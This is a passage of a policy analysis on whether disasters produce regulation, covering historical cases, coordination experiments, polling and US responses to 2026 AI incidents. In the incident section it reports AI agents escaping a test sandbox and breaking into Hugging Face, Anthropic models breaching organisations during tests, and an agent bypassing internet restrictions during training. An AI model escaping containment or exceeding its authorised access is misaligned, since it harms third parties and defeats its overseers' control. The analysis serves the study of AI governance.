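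Senator Estes Kefauver had begun hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly because of its high prices, and introduced a bill in April 1961. By June 1962 other senators had removed much of it. The *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story on 15 July. Congress passed a stronger version of the bill with no votes against it, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

The main new requirement was that companies prove through well-controlled studies that a drug works. This had little to do with thalidomide, which worked as a sedative and which the FDA had blocked for safety reasons. Some provisions did address the scandal, such as tighter rules for testing drugs on patients. But the disaster mostly helped to pass a proposal that Kefauver had prepared for other reasons. The final law did not include the price controls he cared about most.

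The amendments are still in force after more than sixty years. Their critics include the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1973 that they had sharply reduced the number of new drugs. But countries with no investment in the American system also came to require proof that drugs work, which suggests that people wanted the rule and were not merely stuck with it. West Germany, where thalidomide did the most damage, did not pass a comprehensive law of this kind until 1976. This fits Nohrstedt and colleagues' finding that worse disasters do not reliably bring more reform.

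### Five conditions for an international agreement

Writers on AI governance argue from cases like these, and from Covid-19, that a disaster is more likely to produce an international agreement if a suitable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests are aligned, and a solution is available. In response to Covid-19, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They adopted one in May 2025 without the United States, and it has no direct enforcement power.

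A rough grading of the cases looks like this:

| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned politics | Solution | Binding text adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Yes | No |
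| Covid-19 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, after years |

Cross-border harm fits the outcomes best. The ozone case counts against requiring a clear cause, and so does the pandemic treaty, since governments still disagree about where the virus came from. All five cases had an existing institution, so they cannot show what happens without one. Cold War rivals would plausibly have needed years to set up a new forum after Chernobyl, but no case in the table can confirm this.

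"Aligned politics" is hard to grade fairly, because the clearest sign that governments were aligned is that they signed an agreement. Whoever drew up the list also chose well-documented cases that people in AI governance often cite, rather than a random sample. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of five yes-or-no conditions, which allow 32 combinations. The list is more useful for finding gaps. For example, AI has no body with the IAEA's technical staff and standing among rival governments, and investigators may struggle to establish whether a model, its developer or a user caused an accident.

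The conditions also concern treaties, whereas most rules for frontier AI are national. The United States reformed its drug law and Germany closed its reactors after disasters abroad that were far larger than any at home. Both countries already had a proposal or an earlier law to draw on, and their politicians had a reason to act quickly.

### The dispute about warning shots

Some AI safety writers want advocates to plan for warning shots, such as a model attempting something harmful and failing in public. They think such partial failures have become more likely, because companies replace their models often and a model can be very capable at one task and poor at the next. Early arguments about dangerous AI often assumed instead that a system would seem safe until it was too late to stop it. These writers suggest deciding in advance which events should trigger which responses, since people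 will be under pressure to explain an incident away afterwards.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks many of her allies expect too much from events that might warn people about the dangers of AI. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines that an AI system in charge of intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people do not believe them. She argues that an event can work as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and see what to do next. She therefore wants campaigners to explain the danger before a disaster happens.

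Three Mile Island supports her argument in one respect, because *The China Syndrome* had just given millions of people a story that the accident fitted. Germany's response to Fukushima also supports it, because a long campaign had taught voters to see such an accident as a warning about their own reactors. The Chernobyl conventions support it less, because officials negotiated them in private from guidelines that few citizens had heard of. For technical agreements like these, having a draft ready may matter more than preparing the public.

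A comment under Elmore's essay quotes a different objection from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argues that a warning shot by definition does little harm, so people can treat it as proof that the danger is exaggerated. They fix the immediate fault and grow used to such events. An example from nuclear power is the September 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The same type of valve stuck open there as at Three Mile Island eighteen months later, and the operators also cut back the emergency water. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power, someone noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes, and the core was unharmed. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but these had not reached Three Mile Island by the time its valve stuck.

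An alarming event can also speed up the activity that safety advocates want to slow down. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It hurt nobody, and Americans had already heard reports of Soviet progress in rockets and nuclear weapons, but many now feared that the next satellite could carry a bomb. Within a year Congress had created NASA and passed a law to fund education in science and languages. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget was three times its level before Sputnik.

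Here too, part of the response was an old proposal. Vannevar Bush, who directed American research in the Second World War, had wanted the National Science Foundation to start with $33.5 million a year, but Congress gave it $3.5 million in its first full year. Supporters of faster research therefore had plans ready in 1957. An agreement to limit the competition took much longer, and the treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit dates from 1967.

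The investor Marc Andreessen called the release of DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" in January 2025, and many American politicians also took it as a reason to move faster. An accident could have the same effect. If a Chinese AI agent shut down American hospitals when Congress had a finished bill to fund military AI but only a rough draft of a licensing law, Congress would probably pass the funding bill first.

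## Experiments and polls on how support for rules grows

Researchers can seldom tell from the history of an accident how many people wanted stricter rules the day before, or how many more supporters those rules needed. In a laboratory, they can set the number of supporters and repeat the same situation with new groups. Pollsters can ask real voters about real AI rules, but they can't control the news.

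### A committed minority

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a small group that never gives up can change what everyone else does. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own choices and their partners'. Every group soon settled on one name.

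The researchers then added confederates who always used the same new name. In five groups, confederates made up at most 21% of the players, and on average 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25 to 31%, and between 72 and 100% of the other players switched. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

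A quarter of a group can win over the rest with the help of chance. Suppose each player remembers the names their last twelve partners used and uses whichever was more common. If a quarter of partners use the new name, a player has about a 1.4% chance of having met it at least seven times in those twelve meetings. If 15% of partners use it, the chance is about 0.07%, some twenty times smaller. Each player who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, and this positive feedback makes further switches more likely.

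Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. In their simulations, people with short memories tipped more easily, and it took a slightly larger minority to move people biased towards the old name. Ten small groups also can't locate the tipping point precisely. One person in a group of 24 is about 4%, which is the whole gap between the largest minority that failed and the smallest that succeeded.

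The naming game is a weak model of lawmaking because no player had any reason to care which name the group chose. They were paid to match, so once enough others had switched, they had no reason to keep the old name. A company that would have to delay a product under a licensing law has a reason to resist it however many people support it. The confederates also faced no equally stubborn opponents, whereas AI legislation has committed lobbyists on both sides. Passing a bill also takes more than 25% of a parliament. The experiment probably applies better to informal habits among AI companies, such as publishing a safety report with each new model, where a company may mainly want to do what the others do.

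### When nobody knows where the danger lies

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) gave people a stronger reason not to cooperate. Four hundred students in Germany played in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips, the first ten at a cost of €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Each chip contributed paid every player in the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before contributing, players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

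Including their starting money, players would each finish with €32.50 if everyone contributed 15 chips, and with €16 if nobody contributed. If the others have contributed their share, a player who holds back one €1 chip saves €1 but loses €15. Eight of the ten groups reached the target. In each of the other two, one player contributed far less than promised.

In another version, a spinning wheel set the target between 100 and 200 chips after everyone had contributed. The players would still do best as a group by buying all 200 chips, which would leave them with €30 each. But each expensive chip now reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer. With the usual €0.05, the buyer gets back €0.20 for the €1 spent. On average the groups proposed a target of 166 chips, pledged 158 and contributed 77, and all ten groups suffered the loss.

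Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not stop groups from reaching the target. All ten succeeded when they knew the target was 150, although the wheel could set the loss anywhere from €10 to €20.

The same calculation predicts how much uncertainty cooperation can survive. If the possible targets span R chips, one more chip reduces the expected loss by €15/R. Buying it is worthwhile if:

15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1

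This requires R to be at most about 15.8. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested ranges above and below that limit.

| Possible targets | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---:|---:|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
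| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

At 145 to 155, the other six groups had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. At 140 to 160, every group suffered it. The results for 150 and for 100 to 200 match the 2012 results exactly, so the two papers probably share those groups, which would leave only the middle three rows as new evidence.

For AI, the target corresponds to the level of precaution that would prevent a catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about that level. An incident might settle part of the disagreement without increasing cooperation. According to the theory behind the game, even halving the range of possible targets, from 100 chips to 50, would give players no reason to contribute more. AI developers may be worse off than these players, who at least knew that every target in the range was equally likely. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty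 in a public goods game*, uncertainty was most harmful when players didn't know the odds either. Still, an uncertain threshold seems to be better than none, since groups cooperate more when they know that one exists somewhere, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies these games to AI companies' safety policies, but slightly misstates the result by writing that cooperation also collapses when the consequences are uncertain. Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies and government agencies would file their plans for particular emergencies. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, early signals of willingness to contribute helped groups, but 82% of players facing the widest range contributed less than they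 had pledged. The plans would therefore need something to back them up, such as the bonds Mengesha suggests, which companies would forfeit if they failed to act.

Barrett and Dannenberg recommend a penalty that doesn't depend on finding the danger point, such as the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with countries that stayed outside it. A legal threshold has a similar advantage. Companies know exactly which models New York's threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers, even though nobody knows whether serious danger begins there. A fine they know they would face may influence them more than an uncertain catastrophe.

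The players were students with equal resources, and none of them could gain by being first, as an AI company might hope to. They were also more generous than theory predicts. When the range was widest, 30% contributed nothing, but 36% contributed ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. AI companies might likewise adopt inexpensive precautions without a law but refuse costly ones.

### Opinion before and after July 2026

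A survey experiment would be the most direct test of whether an incident increases support for AI rules. Researchers would show half of a random sample a news report about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face and the other half an unrelated report, then ask everyone the same question about regulation, and again a month later. With 1,000 people in each half, a difference of about 4.5 percentage points would be statistically significant by the usual standard. Published experiments of this kind on AI incidents are hard to find, though some may exist.

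The closest experiment to a test of how incidents affect support for AI rules is probably *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Respondents compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. The proposals differed in features such as whether they aimed at safety or innovation and whether governments or technology firms would be in charge. This design can show which rules people prefer, but none of the respondents read about an incident. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examined whether trust and perceived risk predicted support for slowing or banning advanced AI among 1,099 Americans in 2023. A correlation between perceived risk and support can't show that one causes the other, since dislike of technology companies may contribute to both.

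Repeated polls are useful only if the wording stays the same. The best series is from Quinnipiac University, which has asked Americans three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. The figures for 2025 and March 2026 are in the trend tables of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), and the latest figures are in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

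| Poll published | More harm | More good | No opinion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

Opinion worsened by 11 points in the year before the July break-in, then barely moved in the six months that included it. The largest shift in this series therefore happened without a triggering incident on the scale of the break-in. However, the question is about daily life, and someone can fear hackers' AI agents without expecting any harm at home. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities also rose before the break-in, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete* (2026).

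A Reuters/Ipsos series points slightly the other way. In September 2026, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the series began in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster*. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if August's had a similar number, a three-point rise could easily be chance. Even a real rise might have had little to do with what happened in July, since a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic and AI companies called for a slowdown in September.

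Questions about regulation itself are harder to compare over time. In the spring of 2026, 65% of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Its next survey ran from 16 June to 19 July (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026, topline report), so most of the interviews probably took place before the break-in was news. A third survey with the same wording would be valuable.

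The Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026 found less support for caution than two earlier polls, but differences in the questions could explain both gaps. In July 2023, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development, according to a YouGov poll reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) and commissioned by a think tank that favours caution. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing down would be a good thing, but only 13% said it would be bad, and the remaining third were unsure or didn't answer. In December 2025, 80% of voters chose careful development over rapid development, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, while 73% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents chose safety over staying ahead of other countries.

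Support may also have been too high already for an incident to raise it much. In September 2026, 86% of Americans polled by Quinnipiac University wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. A further incident could still make existing supporters care more.

### Support and priority

Politicians can safely ignore a popular rule if few people base their vote on it. Emerson College Polling surveyed 1,100 likely voters on 19 and 20 July (*Opposition to data centers growing*, 2026). Asked for their top issue, 28% named threats to democracy, 27% the economy, 16% immigration and 13% healthcare. That leaves 16% for all other issues combined, including AI.

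People also want things that conflict with strict rules. In mid-September, most of the 2,051 Americans surveyed for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) worried that AI models would harm people on their own initiative, and more wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. But most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. In October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise human control of AI, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers, so a legislator could cite the poll equally well for a safety law or a retraining programme.

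The strongest evidence that AI influenced votes comes from the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, which gave Democrats control of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports one exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) attribute a similar finding to NBC and write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy.

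The figure probably comes from a large joint survey. The polling firm SSRS interviewed tens of thousands of voters for several news outlets, with a margin of error of 0.6 points for the full sample, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026). Sampling error is therefore a minor concern, but "AI and data centers" combines two subjects. A voter who fears that AI agents will escape human control and a voter who fears a higher electricity bill would give the same answer. The question may have been only about data centers, since CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives its subject as "AI data centers".

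Many people who oppose data centres have reasons unrelated to the safety of AI models. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65% opposed building a data centre in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. However, CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good also opposed data centres near them. These surveys don't show how many opponents were thinking about safety.

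Voters could also rate several factors as major, and 56% was not high compared with some of the others. In the exit poll results CBS News (2026) published on election night, roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to choose a single most important issue, they most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy.

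Pollsters could separate the concerns by asking a random half of voters about "data centers near you" and the other half about "safety rules for powerful AI models". Until they do, a politician could plausibly satisfy the 56% with a law on electricity prices that leaves the rules for frontier AI unchanged.

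## What governments and companies did after the 2026 incidents

By early December 2026, nearly five months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Congress had passed no binding law on frontier AI safety. The attack was followed by bills, a voluntary accord and pauses in training. But in November the US government issued a binding rule less than three weeks after a scandal over chip exports, which shows that it can act quickly on AI in some circumstances.

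### The attack and later disclosures

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. They ran in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from outside systems, and OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI didn't notice for days, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026). About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026).

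OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported a fourth case in September.

A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a cluster after July, but part of that cluster probably comes from companies rechecking their old tests. The first well-known incident in a field can make later ones look more frequent than they are.

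### Bills in Congress

On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, says the attack prompted the bill. It would require companies to keep a way to slow or shut down their most powerful AI systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency order would cost a company up to $20 million a day.

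The bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Lieu and Moran may have written much of the bill before the attack, with other accidents in mind, but rushing to draft it in two days could have left the same gap. The 1962 drug law was similarly mismatched with the thalidomide case.

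Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, almost certainly in July. The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* gives July as the date, and its source list has a Congress.gov entry dated 23 July. The bill's number, H.R. 9925, also comes shortly after the Kill Switch Act's, H.R. 9917. Crowell & Moring gives June, but Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft under another name that month, which would explain the confusion.

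The June draft shows that Obernolte and Trahan were already working on the proposal before the attack. The attack may have helped them find cosponsors or led them to introduce the bill sooner. On the day of OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner published an AI framework that included mandatory testing of frontier models, according to the law firm Buchanan. He must have written most of it beforehand.

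The Senate was slower. In early June, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, asked his party's members for AI proposals. On 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, he postponed the committee's markup, the session in which members amend bills and vote on them. The parties could not agree on a package, and he hoped to try again in September.

More proposals followed in early September. The Stop Rogue AI Act would give the standards agency NIST a year to write security standards for AI agents, which would be voluntary for most organisations. Several technology companies supported the bill, but Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, noted that other AI bills had made little progress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

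Then a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. A law looked possible for a few days. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) had reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on one with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

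Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September there was almost no chance left of a law before the midterms. On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that their talks had stalled, and Cruz said any markup would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

President Trump had called the danger a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could "self-police". The House was about to leave for six weeks, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Members also disagreed about what a law should contain. House Republican leaders wanted federal rules to override state ones, while Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed this if the federal standard was weak.

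In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposals were in place by late July, but the politics were not favourable. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had already reported on 15 September that no bill seemed to have "a critical mass of support", so this explanation does not rest on hindsight alone. The attack also had a clear cause, one of the five conditions that writers draw from past disasters, but this was not enough.

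### After the election

On 3 November, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, as Lau and colleagues report. When they take control in January, they will still need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted the same way, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

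The proposals have become stricter since July. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for audits, incident reports and transparency. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised version with two newer proposals. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and let the government block dangerous models.

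Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast models' abilities grow. It includes an emergency power to halt models almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only 18 months after it passed.

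A stricter bill may also be harder to pass. Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's new version by early December, so the FRONTIER Act may have lost its leading Republican. There was still no consensus on the core of a federal law, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. The Kill Switch Act was in committee in late November. Lieu wanted a vote before Congress ended on 3 January. Without one, he would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress.

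The House has not even settled who should handle AI. Some Democrats want a special committee on it, and incoming leaders of existing committees have lobbied against the idea to protect their own authority. Baumgartner and Jones describe this kind of contest over venues. It could eventually bring in people with new ideas about AI, but for now legislators have another thing to settle before they can vote.

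On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25, with bipartisan support, to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. Senators had introduced it only in September. The bill would not make AI models safer. It still needed a final vote, but it had already got further than any of the frontier safety bills.

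### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day it became public that the Senate talks had failed, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord relies mainly on internal and external auditors, and no law compels the companies to keep their promises.

The White House's AI task force adopted a charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It also started a 120-day clock, which runs out in mid-February 2027, and told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December it set deadlines with the companies for four central goals.

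By the end of December each company is supposed to have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will check that its models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways, which is close to what happened at Hugging Face. Minimum internal standards are due a month later. But CNA quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) repeats Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding. The accord gives the government no penalty to impose on a company that has no auditor on 1 January.

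Voluntary arrangements can last. The inspection body that American nuclear companies set up after Three Mile Island still exists. However, a federal regulator could also withhold or suspend those companies' licences, so ignoring the inspectors was risky. The AI accord has no such regulator behind it, and Congress would have to create one.

The government may be doing more than its published commitments suggest. Hashim and colleagues write that the licensing in the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, and Republican Senator Josh Hawley said in September that the administration was already doing some testing informally. Companies may therefore be delaying or changing models at officials' request without a public rule. Officials can start a practice like this within days of an incident, but they can drop it just as quickly, and outsiders may not notice.

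In the first week of September, US officials also pressed other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach to AI, so the attack had not made the administration favour regulation in general.

A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to Axios, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. It was therefore not an effect of the incident, although the incident may have widened it.

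### Pauses and promises by companies

The companies could pause work without waiting for a vote. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

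On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI started the large run, one of its agents bypassed internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a broader pause covering other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

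Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is better evidence of restraint than the August pause, since the company gave up a product it was about to sell. But it also had commercial reasons, since customers might sue over a model that exceeds its instructions. A competitor whose model followed instructions more reliably would have no reason to wait.

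Each pause bound only the company that announced it, and OpenAI decided for itself when conditions were safe enough to resume. The August pause continued after the first news reports, but it was meant to be short.

Embedded evaluators could make a more lasting difference. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators could keep checking after a particular fault had been fixed, provided the companies let them see and publish unflattering results. The SAFE AI Act would make a government version compulsory. California has already made published safety frameworks, once voluntary, a legal requirement, so an early promise can make a later law easier to write.

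### The chip-export rule of November

In this hypothetical scenario, a newspaper reported on 29 October that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of an overseas data-centre company was a foreign intelligence asset. They said she had a close relationship with the chief executive of a US chipmaker. The data-centre company was one of the chipmaker's major customers and already faced allegations that it had helped divert restricted chips. The chief executive acknowledged an affair on 8 November and resigned four days later. The board reinstated him on 23 November, after the US president had lobbied its members. He told Congress that he had not known she might be an asset or that chips were being diverted.

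On 16 November, 18 days after the first report, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim rule on a loophole in its export controls that let Chinese AI developers rent computing power in other countries on the most advanced American chips, which they could not freely buy. Exporters now need a licence to supply covered chips to any data centre that gives a company based in China more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same limit applies to companies from other countries, including Russia and Iran.

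The rule took effect on 19 November, followed by a 60-day public comment period. On 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. Data centres that already serve the affected customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so most of the rule's enforcement is still to come.

| Response | Furthest stage by early December | Binding? |
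|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal, in committee | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal, under revision | No |
| SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act | Proposals | No |
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz's talks | Proposal, stalled in September | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary adoption, first deadline 31 December | No |
| Company pauses | Voluntary action, with OpenAI's first pause over in August | No |
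| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary promise | No |
| FTC investigation | Early enforcement of existing law, begun before OpenAI's disclosure | Yes |
| Remote-access chip rule | Adoption, in force since 19 November | Yes |
| Megaspeed's Entity List entry | Enforcement of existing controls | Yes |

### Why the chip rule came faster

The Commerce Department already had legal authority over chip exports, so it did not need the votes of 60 senators, and it could put the rule into effect before hearing comments. The frontier AI bills, by contrast, would create the powers an agency would need to order an unsafe model off the market. The European Commission's response fits this explanation, since the Commission already had powers over AI developers and used them to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents.

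A lack of legal authority cannot fully explain why the administration did not do more about frontier AI, because it was plainly unwilling to impose strict rules. Trump wrote in September, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" If he was right, the administration could have done more without Congress and chose not to. But he did not specify the powers, and a general power to prosecute a company for hacking is different from a power to approve its models.

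In chip controls too, having the authority to act does not ensure that an agency acts quickly. Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed before the department passed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted the agents. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce could presumably have listed the company earlier, but it did so only 25 days after the scandal broke. Public attention seems to have prompted the listing.

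The scandal may have had less influence on the new rule itself. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls the rule "long-awaited", and officials probably did not draft such a detailed worldwide control from scratch in 18 days. They described it as a "logical extension of existing controls". Mint's *Nvidia chip row* notes that the rule's text does not mention the Megaspeed investigation. But some parts of the rule surprised specialists, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials may have had most of a draft ready and used the scandal to finish it, or may have planned to publish in November anyway.

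Having a draft ready does not explain why policy moved faster on chips than on frontier safety, because Congress also had text for a safety bill within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. Drafts probably affect what a government adopts more than whether it adopts anything.

A rival explanation is political rather than legal. Limits on chip exports mainly target Chinese companies, and politicians in both parties like to be seen as tough on China. Frontier safety rules would restrict American companies, and Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought the United States would lose its lead over China. A visible new rule also helped the administration defend itself at a time when journalists and members of both parties were asking why it had approved so many chip sales, and Democrats had just won the power to issue subpoenas.

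The annual defence bill could help separate these explanations. Members of Congress want to attach chip restrictions to it, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, and both Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries have voiced support. These restrictions would require a statute, as frontier safety rules would, so the department's existing authority gives chips no advantage in Congress. If the restrictions pass while the safety bills wait, politics and having a bill that Congress must pass anyway would look more important than they do now, though this would be only one comparison.

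Rules made quickly may also not last. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to affiliates of listed companies on 30 September 2025, then suspended the change about six weeks later, until November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The November rule then tightened controls again and abolished a January 2025 Biden administration rule that the government had never enforced.

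This is close to the opposite of lock-in, because one agency can change the policy alone in response to each new political priority or trade dispute. A statute on frontier AI would be much harder to pass, but also harder for a single official to suspend. Advocates who want a quick response to the next AI incident may prefer to give an agency broad powers, but they would then depend on whoever runs it.

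### Other causes of the response

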